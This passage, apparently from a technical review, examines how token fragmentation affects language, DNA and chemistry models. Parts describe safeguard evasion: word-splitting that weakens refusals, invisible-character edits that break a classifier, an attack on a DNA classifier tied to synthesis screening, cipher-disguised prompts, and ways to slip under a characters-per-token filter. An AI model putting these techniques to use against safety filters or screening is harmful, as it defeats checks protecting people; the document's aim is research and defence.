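The averages somewhat understate the loss in performance, because a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. COPA, a test of cause and effect, has two options per question. When the text was split into single characters, OLMo-2's accuracy on COPA fell from 93.8% to 60.2%, so it kept 64% of its score. But guessing gives 50%, so the model kept only 23% of its lead over guessing.

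All three models did better on free-form answers than on multiple choice. With random tokens, Llama kept 90.3% of its score on free-form answers and 85.6% on multiple choice. The models wrote their answers in normal tokens even when the question was fragmented, and the researchers suggest that a longer answer gives the model some familiar text to continue from.

So a model can lose accuracy without losing any information, but a good instruction-tuned model doesn't lose much.

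### Length or unfamiliar tokens

The researchers varied how finely the text was split using BPE-dropout, which skips each merge with a set probability. They grouped the encodings by their length relative to the canonical one. Averaged across tasks, the models kept less of their score as the encoding grew longer, a statistically significant trend (p = 0.003).

This fits the first two explanations equally well, because a skipped merge both lengthens the sequence and replaces a familiar token with less familiar pieces.

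*Broken Tokens?* also includes four tasks on which an unusual encoding helps, and these distinguish better between the explanations. The scores are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Encoding | Canonical | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | single characters | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Find words for an acronym | single characters | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choose the right description of some code | single characters | 68.6% | 82.9% |
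| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | digits grouped from the right | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The researchers chose tasks that seemed to depend on spelling or digit positions, so the gains don't mean that smaller tokens help in general. Smaller tokens can even hurt on spelling tasks. On CUTE, an existing test of how well models know the characters in their tokens, the character encoding lowered Llama's score from 68.0% to 52.7%.

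Still, the code result is hard to explain if longer input by itself makes answers worse. With one token per character, the prompts were probably three or four times as long as usual, yet the model chose the right description 14 percentage points more often.

In the arithmetic task, the number of tokens doesn't change. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so it splits 8492079913 into "849", "207", "991", "3". Grouping from the right gives "8", "492", "079", "913", which matches the way people write 8,492,079,913. This alternative nearly doubled accuracy, so token boundaries can matter a great deal even when the length and the information stay the same. An encoding that the model rarely or never saw in training can also be better than the canonical one.

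### Why instruction-tuned models cope

Base models, which have not been instruction-tuned, have only learned to continue text. When the researchers gave them questions split into single characters, the answers were mostly nonsense. One model answered a request for a recipe with phrases like "haviin gauests at your hoome". The researchers measured the share of words in each answer that were among the 10,000 most common English words, and no base model scored above 0.317.

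Most of the improvement came from the first stage of instruction tuning, in which the model trains on example questions and answers. To find out why, the researchers tuned a small Llama model in several ways. The normal method gave a spelling score of 0.786, but without the formatting that separates the question from the answer, the score was 0.07. Replacing that formatting with the plain labels "Question" and "Answer" worked about as well. The improvement seems to come from the model learning to treat the question and the answer as separate texts, so that the answer doesn't have to match the question's style.

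The proposed explanation is that both kinds of model treat fragmented text as misspelled. A base model continues in the same misspelled style, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to write a fluent answer whatever the question looks like. Two tests on Llama-3.1-8B support this. The first asked the models to repeat a word split into unusual tokens. The base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the tuned model 92.0%, so both could recognize the words. The second asked them to tell a real misspelling in its normal tokens from the correct word in unusual tokens. The base model scored 48.2% and the tuned model 55.8%, where guessing gives 50%.

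If a correctly spelled word split into unusual tokens is hard to tell from a misspelled one, part of a typo's effect probably comes from the tokens and not from the wrong letter. Models' tolerance for fragmented questions doesn't extend to all their behaviour. Li, Wu and Liu (2026) found in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* that splitting harm-related words weakens refusal in five open model families.

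### Re-encoding compared with typos

*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* directly compares the effects of split tokens and typos. The researchers chose a share of the tokens in each prompt and either split each one at random or put a typo in it, by doubling a letter or replacing it with one from a neighbouring key. They made 30 versions of every problem with split tokens at each of five shares, from 20% to 100%, and made the versions with typos in a similar way. OLMo-2 7B answered each version once. The score is the proportion of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts.

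On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the model solved fewer problems with re-encoded prompts than with typos at every value of k, even though re-encoding keeps every letter. The same was usually true on GSM8K. On both, the model did best when the prompts were unaltered and its answers varied randomly instead.

The researchers think typos produce more varied attempts because they change the prompt's content as well as its tokens, which makes it more likely that at least one attempt will succeed. That is possible, but the two treatments also differ in strength. The re-encoded prompts were longer than those with typos, which suggests that a random split usually breaks a token into more pieces than one wrong letter does. In the programming problems, the typos appeared only in the English description of the task, not in the surrounding code. The paper mentions no such limit for re-encoding.

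So the comparison shows that heavy fragmentation that loses no letters can do more damage than light fragmentation that loses some. It doesn't show that a wrong letter is harmless. Among the re-encoded prompts, the model also failed more often as the share of split tokens rose.

Fragmented text occasionally helps. The model solved some programming problems only when the prompt had an unusual encoding, because changing the encoding changes the computation that produces the program.

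Another experiment in the same study tested whether the information in a text survives re-encoding. The researchers gave OLMo-2-7B a Wikipedia passage split randomly into tokens, followed by the same passage in canonical tokens, and told it that the two texts were identical. They then measured how well it predicted the second copy. Without the first copy, the model's average uncertainty was about 2.5 nats per token, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 8%. With the fragmented copy in front, it was 0.06 nats, or a probability of about 94%, so the model could recover almost the entire passage from the fragments.

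Yang and colleagues (2026), cited in the study, argue that this recovery happens in a model's early layers, where attention among a word's characters reassembles them into something close to the word's normal representation. The comparison of OLMo-2's internal representations only partly agrees with this. During training, the difference between the canonical and re-encoded versions of a prompt shrank in most layers but didn't vanish, and it grew in the final layer. The same happened with typos.

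Information does matter when an edit removes enough of it, as the word edits in the noise study by Tao and colleagues showed.

### The same edits with different tokenizers

Another way to separate the explanations is to keep the edit the same and change the tokenizer. Every model then loses the same letters, and only the tokens differ. Existing models such as Qwen and Llama are poorly suited to this comparison because they also differ in training text and design. *TokSuite* therefore trained fourteen models of about one billion parameters each, with the same design and mix of training text but a different existing tokenizer for each. If two tokenizers shared a token, it started with the same embedding in both models.

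Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, but the amount of text differed. A tokenizer with longer tokens fits more text into the same number of tokens, so the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer trained on nearly five times as much text as the ByT5 model. Giving all the models the same text would have meant different numbers of training steps, which the researchers considered a worse problem. As a check, they also trained four models on equal amounts of text.

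The benchmark starts from very easy questions, such as completing "The capital of France is". It uses 40 general questions in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish, plus 20 on maths and 44 on science and technology. More than 70% of the models answered each original question correctly, so most errors on the edited versions come from the edit rather than a lack of knowledge. Native speakers wrote the edits to resemble what real users do, such as typing Turkish on an English keyboard, which turns "ş" into "s". These edits produced about 5,000 questions from a small number of originals.

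Two unusual tokenizers held up substantially better than the standard ones:

- ByT5 has no merges and a vocabulary of only 259 tokens.
- TokenMonster looks ahead in the text and revises its choice of tokens, instead of following a list of merge rules.

Typing errors and similar noise did more harm in the other four languages than in English. All fourteen models had trouble with special Unicode styles, such as letters inside circles, and with technical notation, including LaTeX, a typesetting code for formulas. The researchers found the same pattern in models of other sizes.

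ByT5's result is good evidence that fragmentation causes part of the harm. When one plain letter replaces another, ByT5's token count stays the same, and the new token is a letter that is common in its training data. Only the third explanation, the missing letter, is left to account for the harm to ByT5. The other models' input is missing the same letter and usually contains a broken word as well, and most of them did worse.

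The trouble with circled letters fits this too. A circled letter has three or four bytes, so even ByT5, a byte-level model, needs three or four tokens for it instead of the one it needs for a plain letter. Those bytes are also rare in normal text, which makes the sequence less familiar to the model.

TokenMonster's success is harder to explain, because it does use tokens of several characters. Its tokenizer ignores characters missing from its vocabulary, which would remove some edits with strange characters before the text reaches the model, but this can't explain why it also handles plain typos well.

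### Character edits on a small classifier

The closest match between token inflation and wrong answers comes from *Antares-Smaug*, a preprint dated November 2026. It tests Laya, an open model that chooses between options and can't write text. Laya receives a text, a question and a list of named options, such as "positive", "neutral" and "negative" for a customer review, each with a short description. It processes them all in one pass and gives each option a probability. It has 421 million parameters and can take in up to 512 tokens.

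The researchers attacked several versions of Laya by editing 566 texts, each with 3, 5 or 12 answer options. Language models wrote both the texts and the correct answers. The version the paper studies most closely answered 87.1% of the unedited texts correctly. The table shows what share of those correct answers became wrong after the edits.

| Edit | Where | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width spaces | after every character | 72% |
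| Full-width letters | throughout | 71% |
| Cyrillic look-alikes | every letter that has one | 57% |
| Variation selectors | after 30% of characters | 54% |
| Soft hyphens | after 30% of characters | 41% |
| Zero-width spaces | after 30% of characters | 36.5% |
| Cyrillic look-alikes | 30% of letters | 19.7% |
| Combining accents | on some letters | 12.4% |
| Greek look-alikes | 30% of letters | 11.8% |
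| Cyrillic look-alikes | 10% of letters | 5.7% |
| Right-to-left override | a control character | 2.6% |

Variation selectors are invisible characters that normally choose the style of the character before them. A right-to-left override is an invisible character that changes the display direction of text. The paper explains that edits do little harm to a model's answers when they barely change the tokens.

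The worst edits left the model with 28 or 29% of its correct answers. Random guessing would get about 23% of the whole set right, so the model was doing little better than chance.

Across 16 conditions, the researchers compared the growth in token count with the share of answers lost. The rank correlation, which is 1 when both measures rank the conditions identically, was 0.96 for this version, 0.95 for the original Laya and 0.93 for a multilingual one. These results are not fully independent, because all three versions come from the same underlying model and some conditions are the same edit at different strengths. More look-alike letters would naturally cause both more tokens and more errors.

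Truncation could explain some of the correlation. Laya puts the question and options before the text, so an input that is too long loses the end of the text. Adding a zero-width space after every character makes this quite likely for longer texts, as with the detectors that read 512 tokens. A short review like "Wow. Just wow. Incredible service." should still fit easily, since it would need only about 70 tokens at one per character, counting the added spaces. The preprint doesn't report how many of the edited texts exceeded the limit, so we can't tell how much of the 72% comes from truncation.

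However, the model can lose answers even when the text isn't truncated. When 100 words of neutral boilerplate followed the text, the text stayed within the limit, but the model still lost 17% of its correct answers. The researchers had predicted a loss of less than 2%, because they expected boilerplate to matter only by pushing text past the limit. With 300 words, the loss was 16%. Tripling the boilerplate added hundreds of tokens without increasing the loss, so length alone is also a poor explanation for losses of 50 or 70%.

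The severity of the edits does not seem to explain the correlation. The conditions at 30% offer a rough check on severity measured by the number of characters touched. They touch similar shares of the text, though fewer letters may have a Greek look-alike, yet the losses range from 11.8% to 54%. Lost information does not seem to explain the correlation either. Soft hyphens, zero-width spaces and variation selectors keep all the original letters, while look-alikes replace them, yet these invisible characters did more damage, which was again the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

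Unfamiliar tokens are therefore the most likely main cause, though truncation probably contributes in the heaviest edits. The experiment can't confirm this, because the edits that add the most tokens also produce the strangest sequences. Re-encoding the original texts to the same token counts, without adding any characters, would be a better test. The result also may not apply to chatbots. Laya is much smaller than the models in *Broken Tokens?*, which kept 62 to 91% of their scores on text split into single characters, and the preprint's claims don't cover models that write text.

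### When the tokens change but the word doesn't

If models treat unfamiliar tokens as something different from the word they spell, this might also affect what they write. *Say Anything but This* looks for such effects by putting brackets around 5% of the words in news articles, excluding very common words, and asking open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to replace only the marked words. In over 11,000 attempts, the models sometimes replaced a word, sometimes copied it, and sometimes wrote the same word in different tokens, making the "phantom edits" mentioned earlier. For example, a model might receive "unbelievable" as a single token and output "un", "bel", "ievable". Larger models made these errors too.

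Most phantom edits don't add tokens. In a closer study of Gemma3-4B, 78% of them had the same number of tokens as the original word, 19.7% had more and 2.3% had fewer. In 72.2% of cases, one token replaced another. Many of these were pairs like "February" with and without a space in front, which are separate tokens.

The paper argues that the models fail because they mistake a new token sequence for a new word. But the brackets could explain many of the cases with spaces. A word directly after an opening bracket has no space in front of it. If the model copies the word and drops the brackets, the word follows a space again, so its normal token is now the one that includes the space. The model has then failed to replace the word, but its tokens are exactly what the tokenizer would have produced. The brackets can't explain splits like the one in "unbelievable". The models chose each token partly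 at random, which makes an occasional odd split more likely and may have contributed to those cases.

The researchers also blocked the tokens that had led to phantom edits. The share of such errors fell to between 0 and 5%, and the models replaced more words successfully. They conclude that the models already had the ability to replace these words and that the tokenizer had hidden it. However, blocking tokens that spell the original word makes that word harder to write, which pushes the model to choose another. This would increase the number of replacements whatever had caused the errors. The idea that models mistake a re-encoded word for a different one also fits poorly with the repetition test in *Broken Tokens?*, where the Llama models recognized more than 90% of the words presented in unusual tokens.

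## DNA, proteins and other specialised sequences

Most of the edited texts so far have been in English, where spaces confine a typo's effect to one word and a reader can usually guess the intended word. DNA is written with the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for its four chemical units, called bases. Unlike English, it has no spaces or punctuation where a pre-tokenizer could split it. Any order of the four letters is a possible sequence, so a wrong letter doesn't look wrong, even when it has serious effects. Sickle-cell disease, for example, comes from a single A changed to a T in a haemoglobin gene.

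DNA language models learn from genomes, often by predicting hidden parts of a sequence. Researchers use them to find the stretches that switch genes on, to judge mutations and to identify species. Mutations, sequencing errors and differences in where a sequence starts change the models' input even without an adversary.

Invisible characters and look-alike letters matter much less for DNA, because the programs that process it accept so few symbols. In *BarcodeBERT*, Millan Arias, Sadjadi and colleagues (2023) replaced every symbol other than A, C, G and T with N, for "unknown", before training a model to identify invertebrates. After a step like this, an adversary can do little more than replace, insert or delete letters.

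### Three ways to split one sequence

*DNATokenizer* (Niktab and Patel, 2026) compares the common schemes for tokenising DNA. HyenaDNA and Evo 2 use one token per letter. Nucleotide Transformer cuts the sequence into non-overlapping k-mers, typically six letters long. Other models, such as DNABERT-2, use BPE. Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained DNABERT-2 on the genomes of many species.

Millan Arias and colleagues show how DNABERT-2's tokenizer splits the 20-letter sequence CGGGGTCATTCACTTGTTTC before and after two small edits. One edit changes the tenth letter from T to C, and the other inserts an A after the first letter. The table also includes the other two schemes, whose tokens follow from their definitions.

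| Scheme | Original | T changed to C | A inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter per token | 20 tokens | 20 tokens, one different | 21 tokens, one new |
| 6-mers | CGGGGT, CATTCA, CTTGTT, TC | CGGGGT, CATCCA, CTTGTT, TC | CAGGGG, TCATTC, ACTTGT, TTC |
| BPE | CGG, GGTCA, TTCA, CTTGTT, TC | CGG, GGTCA, TCCA, CTTGTT, TC | CAGG, GGTCA, TTCA, CTTGTT, TC |

With one letter per token, a substitution can't change the count, and an insertion adds exactly one token. Edits can't inflate the number of tokens per letter because the scheme already uses a token for every letter, but this also means it needs a lot of computation. In *DNAChunker*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) compared models of equal size on inputs of 16,000 letters. The model with single-letter tokens needed about eleven times as much computation as the one with BPE.

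With 6-mers, a substitution always changes one token and leaves the count the same, while an insertion shifts the start of every later token. Inserting a letter at the front of a 600-letter sequence raises the count from 100 to 101, an inflation ratio of 1.01, but changes nearly every token, so the token edit distance is about 101. A tokenizer can therefore be very unstable with almost no inflation. Zhou and colleagues give this instability as a reason to abandon k-mers, since the model has to learn that two very different token sequences represent nearly the same DNA.

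The limit of one added token depends on how the tokenizer handles leftover letters. The table treats them as one short token. If each leftover letter is instead its own token, deleting one letter from the 600-letter sequence leaves 99 full 6-mers and five single letters, or 104 tokens, four more than before the deletion.

BPE does best in this example. Each edit changes one token, the count stays at five, and after the insertion the old boundaries return at the next token. But BPE does not guarantee that an edit will preserve either the boundaries or the count.

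### How BPE can add tokens to DNA

Genomes contain many repeats, such as CACACA. A toy tokenizer with two merge rules, C + A → CA and CA + CA → CACA, splits the 16-letter repeat CACACACACACACACA into four tokens. Changing the third letter to T gives six tokens ("CA", "T", "A", "CACA", "CACA", "CACA"), 1.5 times as many. Inserting a T after the first letter instead gives seven.

Real vocabularies have the same weakness, because BPE builds tokens from the most frequent strings. Kim and colleagues note that in DNA these are typically simple repeats with no function. Repeats are therefore likely to get the longest tokens, which reach 16 letters in the BPE vocabulary they tested, and an edit can undo the most merges in a long token.

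The rule CA + CA joins a token to itself, so a shift in token boundaries can spread without limit unless a pre-tokenizer stops it. DNABERT-2 has no pre-tokenizer, so a shift can run to the end of a repeat of any length. Zhou and colleagues chose the model's tokenizer library partly because it treats the input as one unbroken stream.

DNABERT-2's tokenizer makes a sequence about five times shorter, so substitutions can't inflate an average sequence by more than about five times. *NucEL* (Ding, Parker and Wen, 2025) reports 0.1 to 0.5 BPE tokens per letter of DNA, depending on the vocabulary. That implies limits of 2 to 10 times, compared with about 4.4 times for English.

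Actual inflation in DNA probably stays well below these limits because the alphabet is so small. There are only 1,364 DNA strings of one to five letters, and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens has room for all of them. When an edit breaks a token, the resulting letters can usually form other tokens of similar length, as when TTCA became TCCA in the table. A typo in an English word, by contrast, can produce a sequence of letters that no single token covers.

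Millan Arias and colleagues suggest instead that a substitution may create a string that isn't in the tokenizer's vocabulary and must be split into single letters. That could happen inside a long token, but it seems unlikely to be typical with a vocabulary as large as DNABERT-2's.

### A score for stability

*DNAChunker* describes a DNA model that learns where to put its token boundaries. A small network reads the sequence letter by letter and starts a new token where a letter's internal representation differs enough from the previous letter's. A second stage groups these tokens into longer ones. The model is trained to keep a third of the positions at each stage, which would give tokens of about three letters after the first stage and nine after the second. The main part of the model reads the second-stage tokens.

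To compare this method with BPE, Kim and colleagues tokenized DNA sequences with and without known human mutations and gave each pair a stability score:

S = ½ × boundary overlap + ½ × token similarity

Boundary overlap is the number of boundary positions that the two tokenizations share, divided by the number that occur in either. Token similarity is based on the token edit distance and is 1 when the mutation leaves the token sequence unchanged.

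Some of the mutations came from ClinVar, a public archive that records whether variants cause disease. The researchers drew 1,000 examples for each ClinVar category. The larger changes, called structural variants, came from HG002, a closely studied reference genome from the Genome in a Bottle (GIAB) project.

| Mutation | BPE | Learned, stage 1 | Learned, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter replaced, benign | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
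| One letter replaced, disease-causing | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| Insertion or deletion, benign | 0.751 | 0.851 | 0.793 |
| Insertion or deletion, disease-causing | 0.743 | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Structural, under 50 letters | 0.712 | 0.756 | 0.698 |
| Structural, 50–200 letters | 0.707 | 0.748 | 0.710 |
| Structural, 200–1,000 letters | 0.681 | 0.718 | 0.701 |
| Structural, 1,000–5,000 letters | 0.546 | 0.589 | 0.551 |
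| Structural, over 5,000 letters | 0.271 | 0.297 | 0.288 |

The paper concludes that learned segmentation is more stable than BPE for nearly all kinds of mutation. This fairly describes stage 1, but stage 2, whose tokens the main network reads, beats BPE in six of the nine rows and loses on single-letter changes, the smallest edits in the test.

The near-perfect scores for single letters depend heavily on the length of the sequence. The paper's other tests of its tokenizer use stretches of about 8,000 letters, or some 1,600 BPE tokens at five letters each. At that length, a score of 0.999 would mean that roughly two to five tokens and boundaries had changed in total. The same number of changes in a 300-letter sequence would give a score between 0.96 and 0.99.

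BPE's scores are also almost the same for benign and disease-causing mutations, so how much a mutation changes the tokens barely indicates whether it harms the patient.

Much of the drop from 0.999 to about 0.75 for insertions and deletions may come from the score itself. The formula doesn't realign the two sequences after an insertion, so every later boundary counts as moved even if the tokens are the same. In the 20-letter example with the inserted A, BPE scores 0.4 and 6-mers score 0.3. If the positions are lined up first, BPE scores 0.9 and 6-mers 0.07, which reflects how the tokens changed much better.

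A rough estimate supports this. Suppose an insertion in the middle of a long sequence changes almost no BPE tokens. Half the boundaries still match, and with one boundary every five letters, about a fifth of the others match by chance. The boundary overlap is then 0.43 and the score 0.71, close to the 0.75 in the table. So BPE may handle insertions nearly as well as substitutions. For the learned tokens, the same estimate gives 0.75 for stage 1 and 0.69 for stage 2. Both real scores are about 0.10 higher than estimated, while BPE's is only about 0.04 higher. Learned segmentation therefore seems to have a real advantage, but part of stage 1's lead comes from its shorter tokens.

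The score doesn't include the number of tokens, so a mutation that adds five tokens can score about the same as one that replaces five. These results are therefore evidence about stability, not inflation.

Kim and colleagues also measured fragmentation in unedited DNA. They located 29 kinds of binding site, where proteins attach to DNA, and three other functional patterns in 10,000 sequences. BPE split each occurrence into 2.47 tokens on average, 6-mers into 2.32 and the learned method into 1.22. The learned method's longer tokens explain only part of the gap, since cutting at random every nine letters would still give about 1.9 tokens. BPE did no better than 6-mers, which ignore the sequence's content, so BPE tokens don't seem to correspond to functional units the way English tokens often correspond to words.

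### Accuracy after small changes

Two papers seem to disagree about whether BPE suits DNA that varies slightly. *BarcodeBERT* studies DNA barcodes, 658-letter stretches of one gene that biologists use to tell animal species apart. Millan Arias and colleagues trained models with several tokenizers and tested whether they could place an unfamiliar species in the right genus. Their best model used non-overlapping 4-mers and was right 78.5% of the time. The same model with DNABERT-2's tokenizer reached 69.9%, and BPE vocabularies made for barcodes reached 63.4% to 68.6%.

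One of the paper's explanations is that BPE output varies greatly between nearly identical sequences. To show this, the researchers compared barcodes from two species of the same genus, for 1,000 genera, counting how many letters and how many tokens differed. With 4-mers, the number of differing tokens closely followed the number of differing letters, as long as the two barcodes were aligned. With BPE, barcodes that differed in only a few letters could have very different tokens.

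But they compared the tokens position by position. If one sequence has an extra token near the start, nearly all later tokens count as different, even when they are the same tokens shifted one place along. The token edit distance would count only the extra token. The finding therefore exaggerates how much of the BPE output changed. It also suggests that small differences between barcodes change BPE's token count, since substitutions that didn't change the count would normally leave the later tokens in place. But it doesn't show how many tokens these differences add.

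*BarcodeBERT* limits the input to 128 tokens for its two larger barcode vocabularies. A 658-letter barcode fits only if its tokens average at least 5.1 letters, so a few extra tokens could cut off the end of a barcode that only just fits.

The other paper, *Evaluation of Coding Schemes for Transformer-based Gene Sequence Modeling* (Gong, Tian and colleagues, 2025), favours BPE. The researchers trained models on tasks such as finding splice sites, where cells cut and rejoin copies of genes, and telling COVID variants apart. They then tested the models on altered sequences. One test replaced letters at both ends, and the other deleted the first three letters and added three random ones at the end. All the models lost a little accuracy. BPE models lost the least, and models with longer k-mers lost more than those with shorter ones.

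Both results can be true, mainly because the studies used different kinds of k-mers. Gong and colleagues used overlapping k-mers, which start at every letter, so ATGCG becomes "ATG", "TGC" and "GCG". A letter in the middle of a sequence belongs to six different 6-mers, and replacing it changes all six. In *BarcodeBERT*, each letter belongs to one 4-mer, so replacing it changes only that one.

The sequences also differ, because barcodes all come from the same stretch of the same gene. They therefore mostly line up, which is ideal for k-mers that don't overlap. Training can help when the start does vary. Millan Arias and colleagues began each training sequence at a random offset of zero to three letters, which raised the 4-mer model's accuracy from 74.2% to 78.5% but lowered the BPE model's by 1.3 percentage points. The 4-mer model was more accurate than the BPE model even without random offsets.

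Finally, one paper makes a claim about tokens and the other about answers. A model can receive quite different tokens and still answer correctly, as the experiments with re-encoded English showed. Gong and colleagues didn't measure how many tokens their edits changed, so their explanation, that small edits alter more of the longer k-mers, is still a guess. It doesn't fit the three-letter shift well, because the shift leaves almost all overlapping k-mers unchanged and only moves them three places earlier. Edits at the very ends also change few tokens, since the first letter of a sequence belongs to only one overlapping k-mer.

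Their models with one letter per token are hard to judge by how much accuracy they lost. On the COVID task, one such model started at 0.11 on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect, so its score had little room to fall. The matching BPE model started at 0.66. Single-letter models can still perform well. One that Ding and colleagues trained in a different way scored 0.90 on splice sites, compared with 0.85 for DNABERT-2.

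### Changing a classifier's answer

In an October 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Krishnan and Rangarajan describe an attack on DNABERT-2. They trained a small classifier on top of the model to decide whether a 300-letter sequence is a promoter, a stretch that helps switch a gene on. A genetic algorithm then searched for the substitutions that most reduced the classifier's confidence, using only the classifier's outputs. It favoured swaps between A and G or between C and T, which are common in evolution, and avoided damaging known functional patterns.

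Two or three substitutions were often enough, and the attack succeeded on 20 to 50% of the sequences. An attack counted as successful if the classifier's confidence fell below a set level or dropped by more than a set amount, even if its answer stayed the same. The share of changed answers may therefore be lower than the success rate. Krishnan and Rangarajan also acknowledge that they assume the edited sequences still do what the originals did. If a substitution disabled a promoter, a changed answer would be correct.

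The post doesn't measure how much the tokenizer contributed. Three letters are 1% of the sequence, but at five letters per token they can fall in three of about 60 tokens, or 5% of the model's input. That could make the model more sensitive to the edits. Or the model may simply have learned to rely on a few important letters, in which case a model that reads single letters would be just as easy to fool. Running the same attack on a single-letter model trained on the same data would help separate these explanations, as would comparing substitutions that change the number of tokens with substitutions that don't.

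Retraining the classifier on 25 to 60 attacked sequences per round made the attack less successful after a few rounds, and accuracy on normal sequences stayed above 90%. The retraining didn't change the tokenizer or the rest of the model, so at least some of the weakness was in the classifier on top. The stakes could be higher for systems that screen orders of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences, where someone might want to get an edited sequence past the check. Krishnan and Rangarajan propose the same kind of test for these systems.

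### Proteins, molecules and program code

Proteins are chains of amino acids, or residues, and biologists write each of the 20 standard amino acids as a letter. Protein models such as Meta's ESM-2 give each residue its own token. As with single-letter DNA models, substituting a residue can't change the number of tokens, and inserting one adds a token. If a protein model used BPE instead, an edit that broke a token might leave smaller pieces than in DNA, because 20 letters form 8,000 strings of three, too many to fit in a vocabulary of 4,096.

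Cells read genes in groups of three letters that don't overlap, and each group stands for one amino acid or a stop signal. Inserting one letter shifts all the later groups, so nearly every amino acid after it can change. A 6-mer tokenizer can likewise change every token after an insertion. This exaggerates the insertion's effect in most of the genome, but inside a gene the cell's own reading changes just as much.

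In chemistry, an edit can add tokens without changing the meaning. Chemists often write molecules in SMILES, a notation that describes a molecule's atoms and bonds in one line of text. Ethanol is "CCO", but it can also be written as "C(C)O" or "C-C-O". With one token per symbol, the first takes three tokens and the others take five each, a ratio of 1.67. The usual protection is to convert every molecule to one standard spelling before tokenizing it. An edit can also change the molecule without changing the token count, as when "CCO" becomes "CCN", which is ethylamine.

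Program code is closer to English, and general-purpose models read it with their usual tokenizers. Changing a single character can change what a program does, as when "<" becomes "<=". Other edits, especially renaming a variable, make no difference to the program. If a variable called "total" appears 40 times in a file of 1,000 tokens, and its name takes one token while the new name "tqtal" takes three, renaming it adds 80 tokens, a ratio of 1.08. Removing extra spaces or comments doesn't undo this, because the new name is as valid as the old one.

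The next table gives upper limits on the inflation ratio for edits that only replace plain letters. The figures for English and code are the average bytes per token with Qwen3.8's tokenizer.

| Sequence | Tokens | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| DNA or protein | one letter each | 1 |
| DNA | 6-mers without overlap | 1 |
| Code from GitHub | BPE (Qwen3.8) | 3.5 |
| English web pages | BPE (Qwen3.8) | 4.4 |
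| DNA | BPE (DNABERT-2) | about 5 |

DNA has the highest limit in the table, but it may be harder to inflate than English with the same number of edits, because the pieces of its broken tokens easily form new tokens. Testing this would require searching for the worst edits to DNA and English texts of equal length, with the same number of edits allowed in each.

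## Detecting and reducing token inflation

Edits that break words into pieces lower a text's average number of characters per token. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) use this average to filter prompts, flagging any that fall below a set threshold.

### Counting characters per token

The filter targets harmful requests disguised in a cipher that the chatbot can interpret but another safety filter can't. In the paper's example, 613 characters of English take 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher moves every letter three places along the alphabet, the text still has 613 characters but takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The filter flags text that falls below 2.92 characters per token for this tokenizer, so it passes the original and flags the enciphered version.

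Zychlinski and Kainan tested the filter on 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets. They disguised each prompt in five ways: the Caesar cipher, reversed text, binary, Base64 (which rewrites a text's bytes using 64 ordinary characters) and "leetspeak" (which replaces nine letters with digits). The last column below is calculated from the paper's accuracy figures and doesn't appear in the paper itself.

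| Tokenizer | Threshold | Accuracy, reversed text | Accuracy, each other disguise | Normal prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% | about 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% | about 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% | about 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% | about 1.2% |

Each accuracy figure comes from testing the filter on the same normal prompts and on texts with one kind of disguise. For every tokenizer, accuracy is identical for four of the five disguises. The most likely reason is that the filter catches nearly all the disguised texts and wrongly flags the same few normal prompts each time. Normal prompts make up half of each test, so the share of them wrongly flagged would be about twice the error rate.

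Even with a false alarm rate of 0.8%, most flagged prompts could be normal, because disguised prompts may be much rarer than that. If one prompt in 1,000 is in cipher, a million prompts contain 1,000 disguised ones, and the filter also flags about 8,000 normal ones. The filter is therefore better suited to choosing prompts for a closer check than to blocking them. The test also doesn't show whether a flagged prompt is harmful, because the labels only record whether the researchers had disguised it.

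The filter's main advantage is that it needs little extra computation, since the system has to tokenize the prompt anyway. The usual alternative is to measure perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts the text, which requires running a model. With three small models, perplexity alone didn't clearly separate normal from disguised prompts, but combining it with characters per token did.

### Other languages, code and names

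The main test used only English prompts. When Zychlinski and Kainan added Chinese and Arabic, the filter could no longer reliably tell normal text from disguised text. This is unsurprising for Chinese, where most words have only one or two characters, so few tokens reach three characters. The problem is worse for languages that a tokenizer splits into many small pieces. MiniCPM5-2B's tokenizer uses nearly three tokens for each Khmer character, so any threshold near 2.7 characters per token would flag all Khmer text.

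The paper's remedy is to run GPT-2's tokenizer as well, because its vocabulary has few tokens for non-Latin scripts. GPT-2 splits the three characters of 你好吗 ("how are you") into six tokens, most of them fragments of characters. Each fragment decodes on its own to at least one replacement character, so decoding the tokens one at a time gives more characters than the text contains. The ratio of decoded length to original length is 1 for English, even in cipher, and above 1 for Chinese and Arabic.

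This identifies the script, so the system can skip the filter for such texts. The paper acknowledges that this leaves disguised Chinese and Arabic unchecked. Enciphered English could also get through if the system exempts every text with a ratio above 1, because adding a single Chinese character to the prompt raises its ratio slightly above 1.

The paper doesn't test code or names. Code from GitHub averages 3.47 characters per token with Qwen3.8's tokenizer, which is above the thresholds but closer to them than English prose is. A table of figures would fall far below them, at one token per digit, as would a list of passwords or a file that legitimately contains Base64. Unfamiliar names probably split like misspelled words. "Crd", for example, has 1.5 characters per token. One such name in a sentence would hardly change the average, but a guest list full of them might trigger the filter.

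### A few edits in a long text

Leetspeak changes every "a", "e", "i" and "o" in a prompt, whereas an adversary who wants to stay unnoticed changes far fewer letters. If edits keep the length in characters the same, the filter flags a text only when

R > original characters per token / threshold

A filter that flags text below 2.69 characters per token would flag English text that starts at 4.43 only if the inflation ratio exceeds 1.65. A text of 1,000 tokens would need about 216 typos that add three tokens each. This filter would therefore miss the attack that pushes a harmful request out of a safety filter's 512-token window, because that attack adds 132 tokens to a 400-token text, which still leaves 3.3 characters per token.

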